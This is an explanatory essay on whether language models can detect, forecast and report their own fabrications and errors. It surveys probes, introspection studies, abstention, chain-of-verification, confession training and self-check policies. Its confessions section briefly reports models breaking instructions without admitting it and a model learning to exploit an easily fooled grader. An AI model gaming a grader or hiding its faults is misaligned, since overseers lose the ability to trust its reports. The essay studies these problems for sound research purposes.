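Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of academic questions. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These similar scores are weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, and a program that always predicted success would have done about as well.

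Their other results are more informative. When the models also saw the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen gets more MMLU questions right. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on the records of eight models. It separated Llama-3.1-8B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for Llama's own self-check. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.71. The self-checks had no comparable training, so the comparison was uneven, but it shows that a separate model trained on a good record of past answers can do better than an untrained self-check.

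Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. On about 80% of factual questions, two models of similar size are either both right or both wrong. Internal activity that predicts Gemma's success therefore usually predicts Llama's success too. So a probe of Gemma's activity could match a probe of Llama's own activity even if each model had private information about its memory.

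To test this, the researchers trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe used one model's activity as it processed a question to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly. On the full question sets, the models' own probes had no consistent advantage over outside probes. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed, a model's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics.

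The advantage is real but very small. When the test added a larger model as an outside predictor, the lead on the trivia set TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over the layers of each model. The published figures imply that Gemma's own probe, which had the largest lead, scored only about 0.53 on these questions. The most informative layer reached about 0.56. These scores are too close to chance (0.5) for a product to rely on them when deciding which answers to withhold.

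The advantage was absent in a model's earliest layers, emerged roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through, and then grew. This pattern suggests that the signal comes from retrieving stored facts, which differ from model to model. By contrast, the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model can read.

### Can a model predict its own behavior?

Predicting what a model will say is different from predicting whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own replies, such as what the second letter of a reply would be. They trained another model on the same records of behavior. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the other model predicting Llama's behavior.

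Binder and colleagues then trained a model further to change its behavior, without training it to predict the change. Its forecasts shifted toward the new behavior, which is hard to explain if the model was only repeating descriptions of itself. This worked on simple tasks but not reliably on more complex ones.

The model may have made these forecasts by silently working out its reply and then reporting the requested detail. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a reader objected that the reply and the forecast could both come from much the same internal process. One of the researchers agreed that this was quite possible and noted that the paper suggests this kind of "self-simulation". Self-simulation still counts as introspection under the paper's definition, which requires only that the information come from the model's internal states and not from its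 training data.

Self-simulation has a weakness as a way to prevent hallucinations. A model that is about to give Gaylord as Claude Shannon's birthplace could correctly predict that its answer will begin with G without detecting that the answer is wrong.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to Binder and colleagues' experiment. First, the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. Second, the experiment did not control for how similar the models were. If Llama's two ways of answering resemble each other more than they resemble another model's, Llama will predict itself better even if it never examines its internal state. A fairer test would compare Llama with a near-copy, or adjust for how closely the models' predictions match.

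*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a similar standard and applies it to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then says which it was. A disjointed sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so correct answers are evidence of introspection only if the model gives them more often than another model that reads the same prompts and sentences.

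*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find evidence of self-knowledge. It tested whether a model's explanations of its own behavior helped other models predict what it would do. These explanations helped more than ones written by outside models, even stronger models. Some of the models had written reasoning that the outside models couldn't see, which might have given them an advantage, but Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also explained themselves better than outside models did.

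Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied whether models could predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program and misstated the range of a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. The researchers collected many such cases and trained models to predict, from a conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change their behavior.

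The training improved the forecasts considerably, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. But the models may have learned from the records which edits tend to matter, as an outsider could, so the improvement alone is not evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect.

The forecasts of refusals in the previous section are also hard to interpret, because Gondil didn't test whether an outside model could predict the refusals as well. The two Claude models predicted their responses to hate speech requests almost perfectly, while every model did worse on weapons, where requests about history or chemistry can resemble harmful ones. An outside model would probably also find hate speech easier to predict than weapons.

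### Information a model contains, uses and can report

Agolli distinguishes three relationships between a model and information about its errors. A model contains the information if someone examining its internal activity could recover it. It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions it reaches or keeps. The information is available to the model's self-assessment if it affects how the model judges its own conclusions.

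Suppose a model's internal activity is different when it guesses "Gaylord" as a birthplace than when it recalls a birthplace correctly. That difference is a warning sign, but the model may still state the guess with full confidence. If the sign makes the model more likely to abstain, the model is using it to decide whether to answer. If the sign leads the model to report low confidence when asked about its answer, the model is using it to assess itself.

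Some methods find signs of error without looking inside the model. Semantic entropy, published in 2024, has a model answer a question several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. "Petoskey" and "Petoskey, Michigan" belong to the same group, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement. With natural logarithms, ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, a six-to-four split has 0.67, and ten different answers have 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Like any comparison of repeated answers, the method misses errors that the model makes every time. It also needs more computation as the number of answers grows.

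A probe can avoid that drawback by reading a single answer as the model produces it. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe on one model and one question set had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's self-check. The model therefore contained information about its errors that its self-check didn't fully reflect. The probes transferred poorly to other question sets, which fits Seo and colleagues' finding that much of a probe's success can depend on the questions.

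*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces a more elaborate reader called Gnosis. It records the final layer's activity for every token, along with the attention patterns that show which earlier tokens the model is drawing on. It compresses them to a fixed size, so a long answer takes little more computation to check than a short one. Small networks then use the compressed records to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

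The researchers trained a separate Gnosis for each model on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, using answer keys to label the model's answers. The table gives the AUROC on new trivia questions for Gnosis and two alternatives, the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities and Gemini 2.5 Pro as an outside judge.

| Model answering | Token probabilities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gnosis |
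|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Gnosis beat Gemini on three of the four models, although it has almost no room to store facts. It also came close to its full accuracy after processing only 40% of an answer, so a product could stop a doubtful answer early. It scored lower, 0.74 to 0.82, on academic questions, which were not in its training.

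One of Ghasemabadi and Niu's tests suggests a simpler explanation for Gnosis's results than the "self-awareness" they describe. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged the trivia answers of Qwen3 4B Thinking with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the version trained on the 4B model itself. The 1.7B model apparently processed the 4B model's answers, so Gnosis was using the internal activity of a model that hadn't written them. If so, most of what Gnosis detects can also be found in the internal activity of a related model processing the same text.

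Even a perfect probe would show only that a model contains information about its errors. Researchers label the model's answers as right or wrong and train the probe to find the patterns that go with errors. The model may never use those patterns and may have no way to report them.

Access to internal activity doesn't always help with prediction either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading another model's activity and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the wording and the behavior it caused, but rarely connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

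### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. In March 2025, Anthropic described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to control whether the model answers. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress this tendency. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as a familiar name.

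The model says it can't answer by default, unless features that respond to familiar names switch off that default. Anthropic suggests that many hallucinations occur when these features switch it off even though the model hasn't stored the requested fact. For example, if someone asks who taught Claude Shannon in primary school, Shannon's name could switch off the default, and the model could make up a plausible name for the teacher.

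Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for athletes or films the model recognized, and others for ones it didn't.

Ferrando et al. could make the model refuse questions about people it had learned about in training, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss, by artificially strengthening these features. They found the features in the base model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. The features appear to work partly by disrupting the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer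 begins.

Recognizing a name is a kind of self-knowledge, because it depends on what the model has stored, but it is a crude guide to whether a particular answer is right. When *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* tested the model in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and manipulating the features worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that when a model hallucinates by retrieving incorrect knowledge, its internal activity is indistinguishable from that behind a correct answer. A mechanism that responds to familiarity would therefore let through both correct answers and hallucinations of this kind.

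### Does internal confidence drive abstention?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They measured a model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

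GPT-4o got 637 of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered 300 correctly and 134 wrongly, and abstained on 566. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would skip than question difficulty was. But it did not abstain very selectively. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones.

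In Agolli's terms, GPT-4o contained more information about its errors than it used in these choices. On a separate set of questions, its answer probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two sets. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions.

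With its confidence unaltered, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, lowering its confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and raising its confidence cut abstention to 7.0%. This is good evidence that Gemma's abstentions depend on its internal confidence. Yet the answers it did give were only 5.5 percentage points more accurate at the most cautious setting (59.2%) than at the least cautious (53.7%).

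Gemma's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were right. Its internal activity just before answering separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. After accounting for confidence, the researchers found no further information about correctness that helped predict when Gemma would abstain. Gemma acted on its confidence and had no separate access to whether it was right.

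The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at identifying errors, but they helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. A model's stated confidence seems to reflect something that affects its decisions, though it doesn't always improve them. The questions were all multiple choice, whereas an assistant writing freely has to recall possible answers as well as choose among them.

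### Can a model report its internal state?

An experiment by Lindsey (2025), which Agolli describes, is the most direct test of whether a model can use internal information to assess itself. Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model while it was running, then asked the model about its own state. The question didn't mention the concept, and no published description of the model could reveal which concept Lindsey had chosen. A correct report therefore had to draw on the model's internal activity.

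The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey concluded that they had a limited form of introspective awareness, but that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The result shows that a model's reports about itself can sometimes draw on internal information, but not that a model can report that a fact is missing from its memory, which it would have to do to warn of a fabrication.

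## Can a model help design safeguards against its own errors?

On June 10, 2026, Bacsich asked Claude Fable 5 whether it still needed an instruction Bacsich routinely gave AI models: never write a web address from memory, and use only addresses found by searching. Publicity for the new model had suggested that it double-checked its facts. Fable replied that the precaution was still necessary and called web addresses the "worst case", because a guessed address can look right but be wrong in some detail.

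It then proposed a safeguard for each of the four kinds of faulty citation that Bacsich listed. Every web address should come from a live search or from a page the model has opened. Software should compare the author, title and year with the page or with the official registry of DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications. The model should put quotation marks only around text it has fetched, and software should search the page for the exact words. For a paraphrase, the model should record a distinctive phrase of 5 to 10 words from the passage it used, so that a person can find the passage and judge in about 30 seconds whether the paraphrase fits.

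Fable also wrote a script that runs the automatic checks on the user's own computer. In a trial, the script accepted a genuine citation and rejected an invented web address and an invented quotation. When it can't read a page, such as a paywalled article, it reports the page separately instead of passing it. Fable offered to flag doubtful paraphrases but left the final decision to a person, because otherwise the model that made the error would also be judging it.

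Other evidence supports much of this advice. Rao and colleagues nearly eliminated dead links by giving models a link checker. But "worst case" would be a poor guide to which error is most common. On HalluHard's questions about research papers, models with web search made unsupported claims at least four times as often as they gave faulty references. A developer who took Fable's remark as a ranking might build a link checker before addressing unsupported claims, the more common error.

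The conversation shows that a model can give sensible advice about its own weaknesses and write a useful tool. A single, lightly edited exchange can't show how often such advice is sound. Bacsich had already brought up web addresses, so the conversation also doesn't show that Fable would have picked them out unprompted.

Fable's claim that it checks its work more readily than earlier models would need testing on many tasks. In its own examples, it checked which software was installed instead of assuming, but found a fault involving an image converter only on a second look.

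### Design advice and decisions during an answer

A forecast of how often a type of error occurs can guide a product's design even if it can't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant invents 5% of the web addresses it cites. A correct forecast of that rate is enough to justify adding a link checker that tests every address. If the assistant instead chooses which addresses to test while it is writing an answer, any invented address it doesn't choose will go untested.

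A forecast used to design safeguards can also be rough. A link checker takes so little work to build that it is worth having whether the error rate is 3% or 13%. If the developer has time for only one safeguard, knowing which error does the most damage may be enough to choose it.

Such a forecast doesn't require self-knowledge either. A model that has read about invented citations can recommend a link checker for the same reasons an experienced engineer would. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, forecasts based on general knowledge predicted the target model's behavior at least as well as those based on self-description. The table gives the correlation between each kind of forecast and the measured behavior.

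| Source of the forecast | Ability by subject | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | +0.83 | +0.53 |

In the first three rows, the models saw the exact test questions. The last row uses only the average of how other models had behaved, with no forecast by any model. This average works well for ability because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model.

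Developers can learn a lot from published error rates for other models. If they ask a model for a forecast, they should probably ask about AI assistants in general rather than about itself. When a high rate would be harmful, models' forecasts for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for a generic agent.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how well a model can use general knowledge to predict test scores before anyone has run the test. They gave GPT-5 descriptions of tests, without the tests' names or results, and had it predict the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On results collected from 2025, its predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. It was also well above chance at predicting which of two parts of a test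 would have the higher score.

In a pilot, seven PhD students specializing in language technology and machine learning made 20 predictions each and were off by an average of 19.6 points. GPT-5 did better on the same descriptions. A forecast with an error of 15 points is far too imprecise to show whether an assistant fabricates 5% or 10% of its citations, but it could help a developer decide what to measure first.

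### What general knowledge misses

General knowledge helps least where a model behaves differently from others. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of whether agents break their policies, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. On one of these tests, other models' measured rates were useless as a forecast (correlation −0.09), and the model's own forecast was hardly better (+0.11). A developer would have to test the model itself to learn about such failures.

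New features create failures that nobody has described yet. Suppose a developer adds a tool that opens PDFs but silently drops everything after page 20. The assistant may then misreport the conclusions of long papers, and it could not have learned to expect this from its training text. The fault that Fable missed was also specific to the software on one system.

Further training can make a model's description of itself outdated. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at predicting that behavior, but the training also changed it. As a result, the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

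A developer can start with a model's list of likely errors, then add the failures that turn up in trials and user complaints. The model's list is least reliable for the newest parts of the product.

### Searching when unsure

Some safeguards use the model's judgment while it is answering. The simplest lets the model search when it is unsure. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news articles of November 17 and 18, 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One of these questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

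The table shows how often three of the five models searched. Technical problems made the results for the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, hard to interpret. The last two columns divide the news questions by whether they contained a clue such as "2025" or "recent".

| Model | Known facts | News | News with a time clue | News without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
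| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Searching raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83%. Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it didn't search for the other 152 questions. It answered "not enough information" to 90 of those, so it apparently had some sign that it lacked the answer but didn't use the tool that could have supplied it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mistral Small was told to search only for current or obscure information and GPT-5 mini, due to a setup mistake, was not.

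The time clues suggest that the models sometimes searched in response to wording, which a simple program could also detect. The test also left out the hardest case, an old, obscure fact that a model confidently misremembers. The models got at least 98.5% of the well-known facts right from memory, and the news questions were about events after their training.

Researchers have started to train models to better judge when to search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that searches more often as its uncertainty rises. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes a search only if the model could have answered from memory or already had enough evidence. Both methods aim to avoid unnecessary searches, but a developer who mainly wants to prevent fabrications should accept more of them, because an extra search usually does less harm than an error.

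Any confidence cut-off will also be somewhat arbitrary. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for their confidence in the same answers using equivalent prompts with different wording. The change in wording moved 4–9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

### Chain-of-Verification

A model can also check a draft before the user sees it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) described an influential early method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and answers them separately, giving Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.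 It then rewrites the list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

Having a model check its own answers works when it makes mistakes in a long answer that it wouldn't make in a short one. Only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B gave in lists were right, but when asked separate questions to check the names, it answered about 70% correctly.

Hiding the draft while the model answers the checking questions helps, because the model tends to repeat mistakes it can see. In biographies, 55.9% of the facts in ordinary drafts had support. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model could see its draft during the check and to 63.7% when it couldn't. Adding a separate step to compare the new answers with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

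The check also removed correct information. It cut the average list from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, but it cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The biographies lost much less correct information. Their average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, which works out to a drop from about 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts and from about 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones.

Llama 65B is far behind current models, so these numbers don't predict how much the method would help now. The method's main weakness remains, because the model checks its answers against the same memory that produced them. Even in 2023, Perplexity's search-based system did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may approve incorrect answers when it has no outside data, and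 combines the method with document search.

### Confessions

A model sometimes has the information it needs to report a fault but doesn't mention it in its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit such faults in a separate report. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. During training, a grader rewards this report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

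In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It said in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

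OpenAI also trained the model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces a grader.

Fabrications are harder for a model to confess than broken instructions. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. A coding agent can report that it didn't run a test because it has a record of what it ran, but a model that has misremembered a court case may have no sign that anything is wrong.

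OpenAI tested hallucinations among other behaviors and says the model was very likely to confess overall. Yona and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that confessions don't carry over to hallucinations. Both could be right, since the average confession rate can be high even if the rate for one type of error is low. Either way, the 4.4% figure isn't an estimate for fabrications.

OpenAI also points out that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. To protect users, a product would have to request the confession before displaying the answer, then handle any faults reported in the confession.

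### Should a self-check overrule an answer?

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a fabrication. A self-check flags 150 answers, of which 60 contain fabrications and 90 are correct. The developer could delete all the flagged answers or have software look them up. In the table, we assume that a lookup is always correct and that the product removes any fabrication the lookup finds.

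| What the product does | Correct answers shown | Fabrications shown | Fabrication rate | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Deletes flagged answers | 810 | 40 | 4.7% | 0 |
| Looks up flagged answers | 900 | 40 | 4.3% | 150 |
| Looks up every answer | 900 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |

Deleting the flagged answers removes 60 fabrications, more than half of the total, but also loses 90 correct answers. Looking up the flagged answers instead removes the same fabrications and keeps the correct answers.

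The self-check correctly classifies 870 of the 1,000 answers, or 87%. But deletion affects only the flagged answers, and 60% of those are correct. Agolli's example of an agent with 1,000 conclusions has the same problem.

The flags still help in choosing which answers to look up, because a flagged answer has a 40% chance of containing a fabrication, compared with 4.7% for an unflagged one. Agolli would therefore use a flag to prompt a closer look, and would let a self-check remove answers only if there is evidence that this improves the results.

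Agolli also shows when a conclusion is worth checking. Suppose a sound conclusion earns 1 point, an unsound one loses 1, and a check that catches every unsound conclusion loses 0.2. The check is worthwhile if the conclusion has more than a 20% chance of being unsound. By that standard, the developer in the example should look up the flagged answers, which have a 40% chance of being unsound, and leave the others, which have a 4.7% chance.

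Disagreement between an answer and a self-check doesn't show which one is wrong. Agolli imagines an agent that correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, and the agent accepts the mistaken warning during its self-check. A second agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, but identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. During its self-check, the agent correctly rejects the conclusion. The first agent should keep its conclusion and the second should drop its own, so no rule based only on the disagreement can be right for both.

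Training a model to make its answers and self-checks agree wouldn't solve this, because it could learn to approve everything it writes. Agolli also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

### The case for deferring to the self-check

The best argument for automatic deletion is that a model may have no way to tell a false alarm from a real one. If it can't, and most alarms are real, its best policy is to delete every flagged conclusion. In Agolli's example, a reviewer flags all 1,000 conclusions, and 900 of them are unsound. Keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800, while deleting them all scores 0.

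The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument about people. To ignore only the mistaken warnings, people would need to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect, which is not normally possible. Some philosophers go further and hold that a credible warning removes the justification for a belief, even if the original reasoning was sound. Otherwise, a reasoner could dismiss any warning by appealing to the belief in question. For example, an assistant could reason that Shannon was born in Gaylord, so any check that flags this claim must be mistaken.

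Agolli replies that a model could ignore some of its self-check's warnings and still do better than one that acts on them all, if it had an internal signal that the self-check can't use. Such a model remains hypothetical.

A developer doesn't need to settle that question to choose a policy. Let f be the share of flagged answers that contain fabrications, and let h be the harm of showing a fabrication, measured against the benefit of showing a correct answer. If lookups aren't possible, deleting flagged answers is better than showing them when

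f × h > 1 − f

In the worked example, f is 0.4, so deletion is better if h is more than 1.5. In Agolli's example, f is 0.9, and deletion is better if h is more than about 0.11. The case for deferring to the self-check is therefore strong when most flags are right or when an error could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, which is far more harmful than a missing answer.

If lookups are possible, they are usually better than deletion. In the example, 150 lookups save 90 correct answers, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than 60% of the value of a correct answer. In practice, some lookups will fail because a page is paywalled or sources conflict. The developer can then withhold the answer if an error would be dangerous, and otherwise show it with a warning.

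### Shared blind spots

Deleting or looking up flagged answers doesn't remove the 40 fabrications that the self-check missed. A second check that independently caught 60% of them would leave 16. But if the model missed them because it has learned false facts, running the same check again may leave nearly all 40.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its own model tends to make. A fair test of a self-check must therefore use the model's real errors, not ones researchers planted.

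In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from the same six models, and the judges were not told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. At these odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70–90% of its own.

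One likely reason is that a model's mistakes tend to be answers it finds plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers it hadn't written. The model corrected 99% of the answers that were unrelated to the question, but only 75% of those that were hardest to spot.

Comparing repeated answers can also miss errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer each time. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions, then had each model answer every question three more times. All three extra answers repeated the mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, though these numbers are small.

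A model can still catch some of its own errors if the check adds something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this. The model can attempt the same question several times and investigate any conflicts between the answers. It can also check one claim at a time, or follow a checklist that people have written from past failures. Errors can still go undetected when nobody examines a claim or when the available evidence can't settle it.

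A second model may also help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the different model, so that model may have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show how well a second model catches mistakes the first one makes on its own.

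Different models can make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Consulting an outside source is therefore often a better check than asking another model.

A model's blind spots can affect the design of a safeguard as well as its use. Fable wrote the citation checker and ran its trial, so a problem it hadn't foreseen could be missing from both. For example, a search for the quoted words would have accepted the quotation that ChatGPT misattributed to Volodymyr Zelensky. People who know of such failures should add them to the tests.

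### A fair test of the forecasts

Researchers could test a model's forecasts of different types of fabrication by combining Blandfort and Pawar's controls with the comparison to people in Park and colleagues' study.

Researchers might start with 400 questions that require cited answers and decide which search tools the model may use. Before showing it any of the questions, they would describe the task and ask what percentage of its answers will contain each type of error. They would give the same description to another model and to people who work with language models, and ask for the same estimates. They would also ask the first model about AI assistants in general, to see whether asking it about itself adds any information.

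After recording all the forecasts, the researchers would have the model answer the questions. Human graders who hadn't seen the forecasts would then check every citation. With 400 answers, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, but not from 8%.

The table shows how the results might look. All the numbers are invented.

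| Type of error | Measured | Model's forecast for itself | Another model's forecast | People's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented address | 2% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong bibliographic detail | 8% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Altered quotation | 5% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Unsupported paraphrase | 35% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Average error of the forecast (points) | | 8.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

In this example, the model is exactly right about two types of error, but its forecast would still mislead a developer. It ranks invented addresses first, so the developer might start with a link checker and neglect unsupported paraphrases, which are much more common. The other model and the people underestimate how common these paraphrases are but still rank them first.

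The researchers should also compare each forecast with the average error rates of other models, which might predict the results just as well. To test for self-knowledge, they could follow Binder and colleagues and train a copy of the model to behave differently, for example by giving the wrong year for conference papers. If the copy has self-knowledge, its forecast should change to match its new behavior, without a similar change in another model's forecast of the copy.

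Finally, the researchers could test whether the forecasts are useful. They would give several teams the same budget, have each team build the safeguards that one forecast suggests, and count the fabrications that still reach users. Another team should get the same budget but no forecast, and spend part of the money on a trial of 50 questions before building its safeguards. If that team did best, developers would have little reason to ask the model for a forecast.
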